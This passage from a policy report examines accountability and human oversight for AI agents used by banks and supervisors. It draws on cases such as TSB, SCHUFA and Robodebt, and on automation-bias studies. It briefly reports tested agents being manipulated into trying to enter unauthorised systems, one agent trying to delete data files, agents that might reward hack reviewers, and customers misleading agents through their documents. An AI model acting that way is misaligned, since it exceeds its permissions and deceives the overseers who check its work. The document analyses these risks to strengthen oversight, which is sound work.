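Dividing a decision can also make it safer. Banks have long required one employee to enter a large payment and another to approve it, so that neither can steal the money alone. Banks can divide powers between agents in the same way. If the agent that investigates an alert cannot close it, a customer who misleads that agent still has to mislead the one that can.

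This separation can help even if both agents run on the same model, provided the second does not simply accept the first one's account. If the second agent reads only the investigator's summary, a customer who misleads the investigator may mislead both. If it reads the customer's documents, the text that misled the investigator may mislead it too. It would be safer for the second agent to work from records the customer cannot write, such as the bank's own payment data.

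In the liquidity example, a checker that compared the draft with the analyst's table would have approved the finding, while one that went back to the bank's return might have caught the footnote. The authority could also use an ordinary program that stops the comparison whenever a bank reports a change in definitions. Such a program can interpret much less than a language model, but it applies the rule every time, however the bank's report is worded.

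A checker also needs the power to stop the work. In the earlier voting example, letting any one agent escalate caught more than twice as many real cases as a majority vote, because a single correct agent could not be outvoted. An orchestrator that can discard a checker's objection to finish on time removes most of that benefit.

The experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues support central checking. Teams whose agents worked separately, with no check before the system combined their outputs, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. When a central coordinator checked the work first, errors still grew, but by a factor of 4.4.

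A checker is useful to the extent that it catches the particular mistakes the first agent makes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An authority could test a checker by collecting 100 of the first agent's drafts that its examiners know to be wrong and counting how many the checker rejects. A checker that catches 80% of errors in general might catch only 30 of those 100.

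## Accountability: who answers for a decision that an agent shaped

Suppose the authority acts on the faulty liquidity finding and orders the bank to hold more cash. The bank loses several months of lending income before anyone notices the lost footnote. Each agent did its job, and a handover template cannot be held accountable, but someone still has to answer to the bank for the order.

### Causing, owning and answering

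Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences. Mark Bovens's similar definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) also requires that the body be able to ask questions and pass judgement. A bank is accountable to its supervisor, which can fine it, and the supervisor is accountable to the courts, which can annul its decisions.

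Accountability differs from causing an outcome and from owning a system. Suppose the agents in case B close an alert about a customer who is laundering money, partly because an outside company's database returned an old address. The database company helped cause the mistake. The bank's technology department owns the system, meaning it pays for the system and arranges repairs. But the authority will question the bank and the executive in charge of financial crime, who may never have heard of the database.

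The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use can change the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can foresee or control what it does. Matthias concluded that society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is fairly responsible for some of what they do.

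The argument needs adjusting for today's agents, because the language model inside an agent usually stays the same between updates. The agent's behaviour is hard to predict for other reasons, such as which documents it reads. The point about control is weaker, because even if a bank cannot predict what an agent will conclude about a customer, it decides whether the agent can close the customer's alert.

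Even without AI agents, so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say which of them is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. The cancelled sanctions payment raises the same problem, because a vendor, a bank and a contractor each contributed a small step. Thompson argued for judging each official's own contribution rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole.

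An institution can address both problems in practice by assigning responsibility in advance, regardless of what turns out to have caused a decision. Many legal systems make a dog's owner pay for a bite without asking whether the owner could have foreseen it. A bank can likewise name one executive who answers for every alert that its agents close. This doesn't refute Matthias, since it may still be unfair to blame that executive morally, but the executive can still be held accountable.

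The public-interest group Finance Watch probably went too far when it told the FSB that AI is by nature at odds with accountability in finance, because the bank that uses an agent can be held accountable even though the agent cannot.

Making an executive responsible for AI agents is useful only if that executive has the power to change or stop them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. If the executive in charge of financial crime cannot see the agents' records or stop them from handling a group of customers, naming that executive gives the authority someone to punish but doesn't make the agents any safer.

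### Boards and senior managers

The FSB's June draft makes a bank's board and senior management responsible for the bank's overall approach to AI. They set limits, which could include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas, and receive regular reports on failures and high-risk uses. They also assign roles. Business units assess the risks of their own AI, a separate risk function challenges those assessments, and internal auditors check the work of both. The draft suggests that staff who did not help design an AI system should monitor it.

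Some large banks record these assignments in a central inventory that lists each AI system's purpose, approvals and responsible staff. For agents, they also list the tools that each one can use. But an inventory can miss agents that business users build themselves, which they can now do with little or no programming. If a branch manager sets up an agent without telling anyone, no executive will know that they answer for it. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, warned the FSB that it expected this trend to make oversight and documentation harder (GFMA, 2026).

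British law goes further than the FSB by attaching responsibility to named people. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only by showing that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

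It isn't obvious which manager should answer for an agent. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the two UK regulators that supervise banks, see no need for a dedicated AI role. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard therefore expects many firms to choose the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology. That choice may suit system failures better than bad judgements. In case B, the chief operations officer can explain why the agents stopped working, but the head of financial crime is better placed to explain why they treated a shell company as harmless. The bank should decide which failures each of them answers for before an alert is mishandled, because otherwise each can blame the other.

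According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some firms say it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand, while the FCA considers it reasonable to expect senior managers to understand them. Much of the dispute depends on what "understand" means. Nobody fully understands how a large language model reaches its output, so requiring managers to do so would amount to a ban. But a manager can know which actions the agents may take, how often they are found to be wrong when a sample of their work is redone, and how to stop them. A manager who doesn't know these things about a system that closes thousands of alerts has a weak claim to have taken reasonable steps.

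The reasonable-steps test also leaves a smaller gap. If the manager did everything a careful person would have done and the agents still missed a launderer, no individual is liable, though the bank may be. That seems fair, and the outcome is much the same when a well-trained human analyst makes an unforeseeable mistake.

The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance leaves the accountability regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, although the law firm expects the regulator to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work and its testing programmes for firms.

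### When an outside vendor runs the agent

A bank that hires a vendor remains accountable. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes financial firms fully responsible for meeting their legal obligations when they use outside technology providers. The FSB's draft takes the same position but is voluntary.

A British case shows that regulators can hold an individual accountable for how a bank oversees a supplier. In 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform that a sister company, Sabis, had built and ran, and many customers could not use their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank managed the outsourcing properly. The platform was not AI, but the same reasoning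 applies to AI agents, because Abarca's responsibility for overseeing the supplier did not depend on who had caused each fault.

Overseeing the supplier of a language model may be harder. GFMA says most of the large language models that financial firms use come from a few providers, which do not give firms access to their training data, testing methods or validation data. Each provider also has its own safety controls and logging, so a bank that uses several has to build separate monitoring for each. In case B, the bank can therefore watch what the agents do but has little evidence about why the underlying model behaves as it does.

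The FSB's main remedy is a contract that gives the bank rights to audit the provider, obtain information and leave the arrangement. If the provider controls updates and the bank cannot return to an earlier version, the contract should also require timely information about changes. This clause would have helped the bank in the invented example where the provider replaced the model before an examiner asked about an old alert, but only if the bank had also kept its own records of the agents' work.

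GFMA replies that banks may lack the bargaining power to obtain such terms and may be unable to switch providers. It has an interest in lighter duties for its members, but those members include some of the largest banks in the world, and a small bank is unlikely to get better terms than they do. GFMA also wants the FSB to recognise "shared responsibility", in which cloud companies, model developers, software integrators and banks each answer for the parts they control.

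Dividing tasks this way makes sense because only the developer can repair the model. But if the companies also divided accountability to the authority or the customer, the problem of many hands would return. A customer whose account the bank has frozen should not have to work out which of four companies made the mistake. The bank can answer to the customer and then recover its costs from the company at fault. If a provider will not supply enough information for the bank to answer properly, the bank can still use the agent for more limited work, such as gathering evidence on alerts but not closing them.

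The consultancy MSP Advisory found a gap in the FSB's draft, which holds institutions accountable for AI they did not build but does not specify which individual is accountable. In Britain, the senior managers' regime identifies that person. Elsewhere, a bank may have to choose someone itself.

Supervisors also expect banks to explain results that a vendor's system produced. An official of the European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU banks, wants human bankers to always be able to tell customers and regulators how AI reached an outcome, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). GFMA says it is unclear whether reasoning traces and execution logs will count as explanations. Traces should count for less than logs, because a trace may not reflect how the model reached its result.

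### Tool, model, outsourced service or employee

How a bank handles an agent depends largely on how the bank classifies it. Each of the four usual classifications comes with an existing set of controls.

| The bank treats the agent as | Usual controls | Who answers for a mistake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Instructions and training for users | The person who used it | Nobody may be using it when it acts |
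| A model | Testing before use, then monitoring | The model's owner in the business | Tests of outputs can miss what the agent is able to do |
| An outsourced service | Contract, audit rights, exit plan | The executive who oversees the supplier | The supplier may not know how the bank has set the agent up |
| An employee | Identity, permissions, a line manager | The line manager and the bank | The agent cannot bear consequences |

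Treating an agent as a tool works for a system that searches documents at an analyst's request, but not in case B, where the agents close alerts that no analyst has opened. The model category covers errors in judgement better, but an agent's permissions matter as much as its accuracy. In the United States, the banking agencies' current principles for model risk also do not apply to generative or agentic AI. The outsourcing category fits the language model in case B but not the instructions, data and connections that the bank added to it.

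UK regulators have said that their existing rules on model risk, outsourcing, operational resilience and senior managers already apply to AI, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. An agent can therefore count as a model under one set of rules and as part of an outsourced service under another. This duplicates some paperwork, but it is safer than letting the bank pick the category with the lightest duties.

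In its draft of June 2026, the FSB leaned towards the fourth category in one place, advising firms that use more and more agents to adapt their human-resources controls "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The analogy is somewhat useful because an agent needs arrangements similar to an employee's. A bank gives each new employee an identity, access to certain systems, a manager and a limit on the payments they can approve, and it removes all of these when the employee leaves. Some banks already "certify" agents for use within set boundaries, much as they authorise a trader to deal in certain products.

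But staff controls also rely on things an agent lacks. An employee can fear dismissal, refuse an improper order, and tell an inquiry what they knew. Copies of the same agent can make the same mistake on every shift, so an error can spread further than one analyst's would. It is sensible to test whether an agent can be manipulated into misusing systems, though no bank would vet a new accountant this way. In one of the FSB's case studies, according to DIGIT, testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

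The final guidance of 15 October dropped the advice. The FSB instead told firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reported. That sentence is the best evidence of why the FSB dropped the advice. A manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may expect it to infer obvious limits, such as not closing 6,000 old alerts to meet a backlog target. The FSB gave more general reasons for strengthening its advice on agents as a whole, citing feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls involved.

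Industry pressure may have contributed to the change in the text. In July, GFMA had asked the FSB to focus on accountability, traceability and oversight instead of describing agents as "synthetic employees". Its letter may not have caused the change, and other respondents may have made the same point.

Another good reason to drop the phrase, whether or not the FSB had it in mind, was that calling the agent an employee suggests it bears some of the responsibility. Air Canada tried a version of this argument after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

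### What an authority owes the bank

A supervisor exercises public power, and a bank cannot switch supervisors the way a customer who dislikes a bank's agents can switch banks. The law therefore requires the supervisor to give reasons for its decisions and gives the bank a way to challenge them.

Before the ECB makes a supervisory decision against a bank, it must normally let the bank comment on the facts and objections, and it must give its reasons in the decision. The bank can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review, a panel of outside experts, to re-examine the decision, and can also challenge it in the EU's General Court.

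In 2020, the General Court annulled fines totalling €4.8 million that the ECB had imposed on the French bank Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries, because the ECB had not explained how it calculated the amounts. The court agreed that the banks had broken the rules by counting new shares towards their core capital without first getting permission. But without knowing the method, the banks could not tell whether the fines were justified, and the court could not review them. In 2021, the ECB published a guide to how it sets penalties.

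Suppose the authority in case A adopts the agents' draft and raises the bank's capital requirement because its credit controls are weaker than those at eight similar banks. The Crédit Agricole rulings suggest that the authority should be able to explain how it got from the evidence to the figure, including why it chose those eight banks. Those rulings concerned fines, however, and how much detail a court demands depends on the kind of decision. Saying that the agent selected the banks would not explain why they were chosen. The authority also could not wait until the bank sued and then ask a language model for a better explanation, because EU courts do not normally let an authority supply missing reasons for the first time in court.

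An agent may make the formal part of the duty to give reasons easier to meet, because it can write ten pages of clear reasons for any finding. EU law treats whether a decision states adequate reasons separately from whether those reasons are right, so a fluent draft could meet the formal requirement even if its reasons are wrong.

EU courts also require an authority to examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. In case A, the agent never opened the internal auditors' report, which showed that the missing approvals came mostly from one branch. If the authority had the report in its files and ignored it, the bank would have a strong argument that the authority had not examined the case carefully, and the authority could not defend itself by saying that its search terms did not match the report's title.

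The bank's chance to comment is probably the best safeguard here. Its managers know about the auditors' report and have every reason to mention it. This only works if the authority discloses enough for them to see what is missing, for example by listing the documents the agents read. Banks also have a right to see the ECB's file on their case, but this right excludes confidential information, which can include internal documents. It is unclear whether an agent's execution log would count as confidential.

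These protections are strongest for formal decisions, but much of supervision is less formal. An examiner may send a letter that recommends changes without ordering them. The bank will usually comply, since it has to deal with the same examiner next year, and it may have nothing to challenge in court. Agents that produce more findings could increase this kind of pressure without increasing the number of decisions a court can review. Since 1994, American law has partly addressed this by requiring the federal banking agencies to let banks appeal examiners' material findings within the agency.

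### When a recommendation counts as the decision

A 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice makes it harder for an authority to argue that its agents decide nothing because they only draft and a person signs.

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for more detail on the data behind the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing business secrecy. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, not SCHUFA.

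The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law would have a gap, because only the lender would be answerable even though only the company that produced the score could explain it. The court dealt with this legal form of the problem of many hands by looking at which step determined the outcome in practice.

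The ruling does not apply directly to the finding in case A, because the law protects people and the finding concerns a company. It could apply if the authority's agents assessed a person, such as a candidate for a bank's board. If an agent recommended rejecting the candidate, and the authority nearly always followed such recommendations, the candidate could argue that the recommendation was the real decision and that the authority owed them human intervention and a chance to contest it. EU institutions such as the ECB are subject to a separate data protection law with much the same restriction.

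The ruling is a useful analogy for case A. If the examiner draws strongly on the draft, the authority should be able to justify the steps that shaped the draft as well as the final signature. That argument would depend heavily on whether the examiner's review is real or nominal.

The ruling is more directly relevant to case B, where some customers are individuals. If an agent's risk score leads the bank to close someone's account, the score may count as the decision even if a clerk carries out the closure. This issue does not arise when the agents dismiss an alert as harmless, because the customer is not harmed. Data protection law therefore protects customers from wrongful suspicion but does not cover missed money laundering, for which the bank answers to its supervisor.

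### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of an automated public process that went badly wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax office records, spread evenly over the year.

A simple example shows the flaw. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost their job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits from January to June. Spread over the year's 26 fortnights, the income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that this person had failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. They would then be asked to prove otherwise, though many people no longer had the payslips.

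The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, called the scheme "crude and cruel". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method might be unlawful. A separate investigation found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct 97 times. It came years after the harm and had to work through a long chain of ministers, managers and advisers, as Thompson would have predicted.

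Robodebt is a useful warning for case A because it reversed the burden of proof. An authority that sends out an agent's draft findings and waits for banks to disprove them does something similar, and agents make it easy to send many. Banks can defend themselves better than most welfare recipients could, but a small bank might accept a wrong finding because contesting it would cost more than accepting it.

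Robodebt offers very little evidence about agents, though, because it used a fixed rule and involved no language model, reasoning or planning. Anyone with a calculator could understand the rule, so opacity did not cause the failure. Officials could have stopped the scheme on the legal advice they already had. The case is no evidence that agents make more mistakes than people or simpler software, and a system that checked each person's payslips might have avoided this mistake.

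An agent's errors may be even harder to put right than Robodebt's. Robodebt applied one rule to everyone, so the government could work out whom the rule had affected. If an agent misjudges different banks for different reasons, an authority that discovers one bad finding cannot use a single rule to locate the rest.

### Which duties bind banks and which bind authorities

The rules for banks' AI mostly do not apply to the authorities that enforce them. The FSB's 12 practices are voluntary and addressed to financial institutions, though an authority could choose to adopt them for its own agents.

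| Duty | Does it bind banks? | Does it bind authorities? |
|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers' regime | Yes | No, but the UK regulators have chosen to apply its main principles to their own senior staff |
| EU rules on outside technology providers | Yes | No |
| Stating reasons for a decision against a bank | No | Yes, for formal decisions |
| EU limits on automated decisions about people | Yes | Yes |
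| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, for uses on its list, such as scoring people's credit | Yes, for uses on its list, but supervising a bank is not among them |

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws, and it covers public bodies as well as companies. Its strictest duties apply to the uses it lists as "high-risk". Amendments in 2026 postponed most of the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce the developers' duties since August 2026.

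For banks, the most important entry on the high-risk list is assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. A bank that uses an agent for this will have to assign capable people to oversee it and keep its logs, and a rejected applicant will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role. Neither of the two invented cases fits the list well, because case A concerns a company and case B concerns money laundering rather than credit. The Act's timetable therefore has limited bearing on either case, and the older duties to give reasons and to examine a case carefully remain the main legal limits on an authority's agents.

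Authorities can also accept some accountability voluntarily by disclosing how they use AI. The OCC says it used AI to help prepare its framework for examining banks' use of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The OCC answers for the whole framework, but its welcome disclosure doesn't show which parts the AI drafted or how much the human changed. This is tolerable for guidance, which banks can read and criticise before anyone applies it to them, but a bank that received a finding with the same one-line note would have good reason to ask for more detail.

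## Human oversight and the use of AI to watch AI

The OCC notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved its AI-assisted framework, which could mean a week of careful checking or one quick read. Institutions promise human oversight of most of the AI they use, but the value of that promise depends on what the reviewer does. In case B, the bank must also decide how to review far more decisions than its staff can read.

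### The forms of oversight

With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect without approval, but a person watches and can step in. A human in command sets the agent's goals and limits without following individual decisions. In a fourth form of oversight, another AI system watches the agent and alerts a person when something looks wrong.

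In case B, an investigator in the loop would approve every alert closure. An investigator on the loop would watch a live list of closures and reopen doubtful ones. A head of financial crime in command would decide which kinds of alert the agents may close. A bank can combine these forms within one system, for example by requiring approval for freezing an account but not for closing an alert.

The FSB's June draft includes all four forms, calling the last one "AI-in-the-loop", but it draws the boundary of "human on the loop" differently. Its example is a chatbot that answers routine questions and calls in staff when it detects a frustrated customer. Nobody monitors the chatbot the rest of the time, so the software determines when a person gets involved. If the agents in case B worked this way, investigators would see only the alerts the agents were unsure about and would miss any confident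 mistakes. A bank that reports having a human on the loop should therefore say whether the person or the agent starts the intervention.

### Sound Practice 10 and the October changes

In Sound Practice 10 of its June draft, the FSB asks institutions to match human oversight to the importance and risk of each use of AI, and to how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. Under the draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The draft also lists ways to stop a system and ways for customers to appeal decisions such as a refused loan.

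The draft suggests having a human in command of highly autonomous systems such as agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) attributes this approach to the limits of human review at scale. The draft still suggests human checkpoints for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope, and approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value.

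These checkpoints appeared in a list of steps that some institutions take. The final October version is firmer. According to The Express Tribune, it calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. DIGIT reports that the revisions also covered documentation, transparency and outside providers. The practices remain a flexible framework, so each bank must still choose its own triggers.

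A trigger for human review works best if ordinary software can test it without relying on the agent. For example, software can check whether the agent is about to freeze an account or whether the payments exceed €50,000. A trigger such as "the case is unusual" requires the agent to judge what is unusual, and an agent that misunderstands a case may classify it as routine.

Triggers based on risky-looking actions could also miss the worst error in case B, which is closing an alert on a customer who is laundering money. Most banks would require approval to freeze an account because that is a drastic step, but closing an alert looks harmless. The bank could require approval for closing any alert above a certain sum, but launderers often split large sums into small payments, and every new trigger adds to the reviewers' work.

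The consultancy Foveal Risk Advisory told the FSB that the draft practice treats oversight entirely as an internal control and neglects what happens when an agent's action affects a consumer's payment rights. "Entirely" is a little strong, since the draft includes customer appeals. But the omission is real, because spotting a wrong payment does not settle who bears the loss.

### How many decisions people can review

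Suppose the agents in case B settle 10,000 alerts a day. At three minutes each, checking them all would take 500 hours a day, which would require about 71 investigators working seven hours each. The bank bought the agents partly to avoid hiring that many people, so it will probably check only some of the decisions.

If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the agents make 200 errors a day. A random 5% sample of a day's decisions contains 500, takes 25 hours to check and includes about 10 of the errors, so the other 190 get through. Random sampling therefore catches few errors, but it is a good way to estimate how many there are. If reviewers find 10 errors in 500 decisions, the true error rate is probably between about 1% and 4%. After five days with the same results, the range narrows to between about 1.5% and 2.6%.

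Reviewers can catch many more errors in the same 25 hours if they check the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose a risk score ranks alerts by payment size, the countries involved and the customer's history, and the 500 highest-scoring alerts contain 60% of the errors. Reviewers would find 120 errors a day instead of 10.

Now suppose that 50 of the 200 errors involve students who let criminals pass money through their accounts in small domestic payments. The score rates all of these alerts as low risk. The table compares three ways to spend the 25 hours. It assumes that errors are evenly spread among the top 500 alerts and that reviewers recognise every error they see.

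| Decisions checked each day | Errors found | Student-account errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 10 | 2.5 |
| The 500 with the highest scores | 120 | 0 |
| The 400 with the highest scores and 100 at random from the rest | 97 | 0.5 |

Checking only the highest scores would never reveal the student accounts. The bank might become more confident in the score, because almost a quarter of the decisions it checked would be wrong. The mixed approach finds 23 fewer errors a day, but it finds about ten student accounts in a month of 20 working days. That may be enough for an investigator to notice the pattern and for the bank to correct the score.

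Using a bad score to choose which decisions to review can be worse than choosing them at random. Suppose the bank reviews the 500 decisions in which the agents expressed the least confidence, but the agents are usually confident when they are wrong. Those 500 decisions might contain only 4 errors, fewer than a random sample of 500 would.

### What a reviewer needs

An investigator can read an agent's summary of an alert in three minutes, but probably can't investigate the customer in that time. If redoing an alert properly takes 20 minutes, the 500 daily checks take 167 hours and require 24 investigators. If a bank allows only three minutes per check, its investigators may be checking only whether the summaries are well written.

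Time is one of several conditions for effective oversight. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a reviewer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. In a bank, these requirements lead to practical conditions that an authority can check.

| Condition | How case B could fail it |
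|---|---|
| Time | An investigator has three minutes for a file that takes 20 |
| Information | The screen shows the agent's summary but not the payments |
| Competence | The investigator has never handled this kind of customer |
| Authority to overrule | Reopening an alert requires a manager's consent and counts against the team's backlog target |
| A record of overruling | Nobody knows how often investigators disagreed with the agents, or who was right |

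The FSB's draft suggests that banks track when people override an agent and look into cases where they consistently approve its recommendations, which it calls rubber-stamping. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If 2% of the closures an agent recommends are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them and has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding no errors in a batch of 50. Approving 500 in a row would be much more suspicious.

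A reviewer who rejects 2% of the agents' closures may be rejecting the wrong ones. The bank could check by mixing in files that it knows the agents got wrong. Airports test security staff in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the bank can estimate that the reviewer catches about 70% of such errors.

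The draft also suggests letting AI systems learn from reviewers' decisions. This could reduce errors, but an agent that learns from every decision may start reward hacking, getting better at producing files that reviewers accept without getting better at finding money laundering. The bank should keep some checks separate and never use their results to adjust the agents.

Volume is less of a problem in case A, where an examiner can read every draft finding. But if the agents produce five drafts in the time a team used to write one, the examiner may have to choose between reviewing them properly and letting them pile up.

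### Automation bias

People with enough time and authority to check a machine's output may still accept it with too little scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. Most of the best experiments on it involve doctors, who, like investigators, judge individual cases from incomplete evidence. In the experiments, however, the researchers usually know the right answer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage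 points after statistical adjustment. No group worked without AI, so some of this difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice.

Rosbach and colleagues separated the two effects in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved the experts' overall performance, but the study found a 7% rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Committing to an estimate first may have protected the experts somewhat, which gives the examiner in case A another reason to list their own priorities before opening the agents'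 draft.

Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to rely on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

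People may defer to any confident adviser, human or machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a national scandal over wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits in which an algorithm had played a role. An examiner who accepts an agent's weak draft might also have accepted one from a junior colleague, but could have asked the colleague which documents they had skipped.

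Reviewers in case B also face the difficulty that errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searching an image for a few seconds is very different from reading a customer's file, but an investigator who has just approved 60 correct closures is probably less alert when reviewing the next one. Medical experiments that plant errors in half the cases may therefore understate the share of errors that reviewers miss in ordinary work.

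### Loss of skill

A bank that relies on its investigators to catch the agents' errors needs them to keep their investigative skills. DIGIT lists deskilling among the risks in the FSB's final report, and recent evidence suggests skills can decline quickly.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

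This was not a randomised trial, so the fall may have other causes. The study covered 795 colonoscopies at the centres in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. A drop of six percentage points within months is still a serious warning, because these doctors had already performed thousands of examinations.

People who rely on AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the task significantly faster. Among those with the assistant, developers who asked it for explanations did better than those who handed over the work. The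 quiz came soon after a short task, so the study does not measure effects over a career.

In case B, new investigators used to learn what an innocent customer looks like by closing thousands of harmless alerts. If the agents close most of those, investigators see mainly suspicious customers and get less practice at telling them from innocent ones. The bank could have investigators work through the random sample from scratch, without seeing the agents' verdicts. This would take 20 minutes per alert instead of three, but it would keep investigators in practice, reduce automation bias and give the bank a more accurate count of the agents' errors.

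### Whether human oversight can legitimise a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people for tasks that experiments suggest people do badly, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The requirement still reassures the public, so it can help a government adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have to repair or abandon. It can also shift blame to the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the mistakes, much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

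Green's remedy is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the proposal.

People sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers saw a risk score for each report of possible abuse or neglect. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. The workers also had information from the calls and other records. An investigator who sees only the agent's summary of an alert has no separate information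 to check it against.

A broader review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. A bank should therefore send reviewers the decisions they make better than the agents do. A human check on other decisions can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as giving customers someone to appeal to.

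These replies weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they do not answer Green's point about evidence, which applies well to case A. The examiner's signature makes the finding look like the authority's own judgement, but as the SCHUFA ruling suggests, a signature means little if the person nearly always follows the recommendation. Before using the agents, the authority could give examiners 20 draft findings, five of them with serious planted flaws, and publish how many of the five they catch. If they catch only one, their approval is a weak safeguard.

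Green's claim about legitimation is harder to test, because it depends on what an authority would have done without the reassurance of a human check. Some authorities would have abandoned a flawed system, but others might have used it with no check at all.

### How reliable AI judges are

Since people cannot read everything, banks and authorities are turning to AI monitors. The FSB's draft accepts that the monitoring of agents may need to be continuous or done by AI, although institutions and individuals remain accountable.

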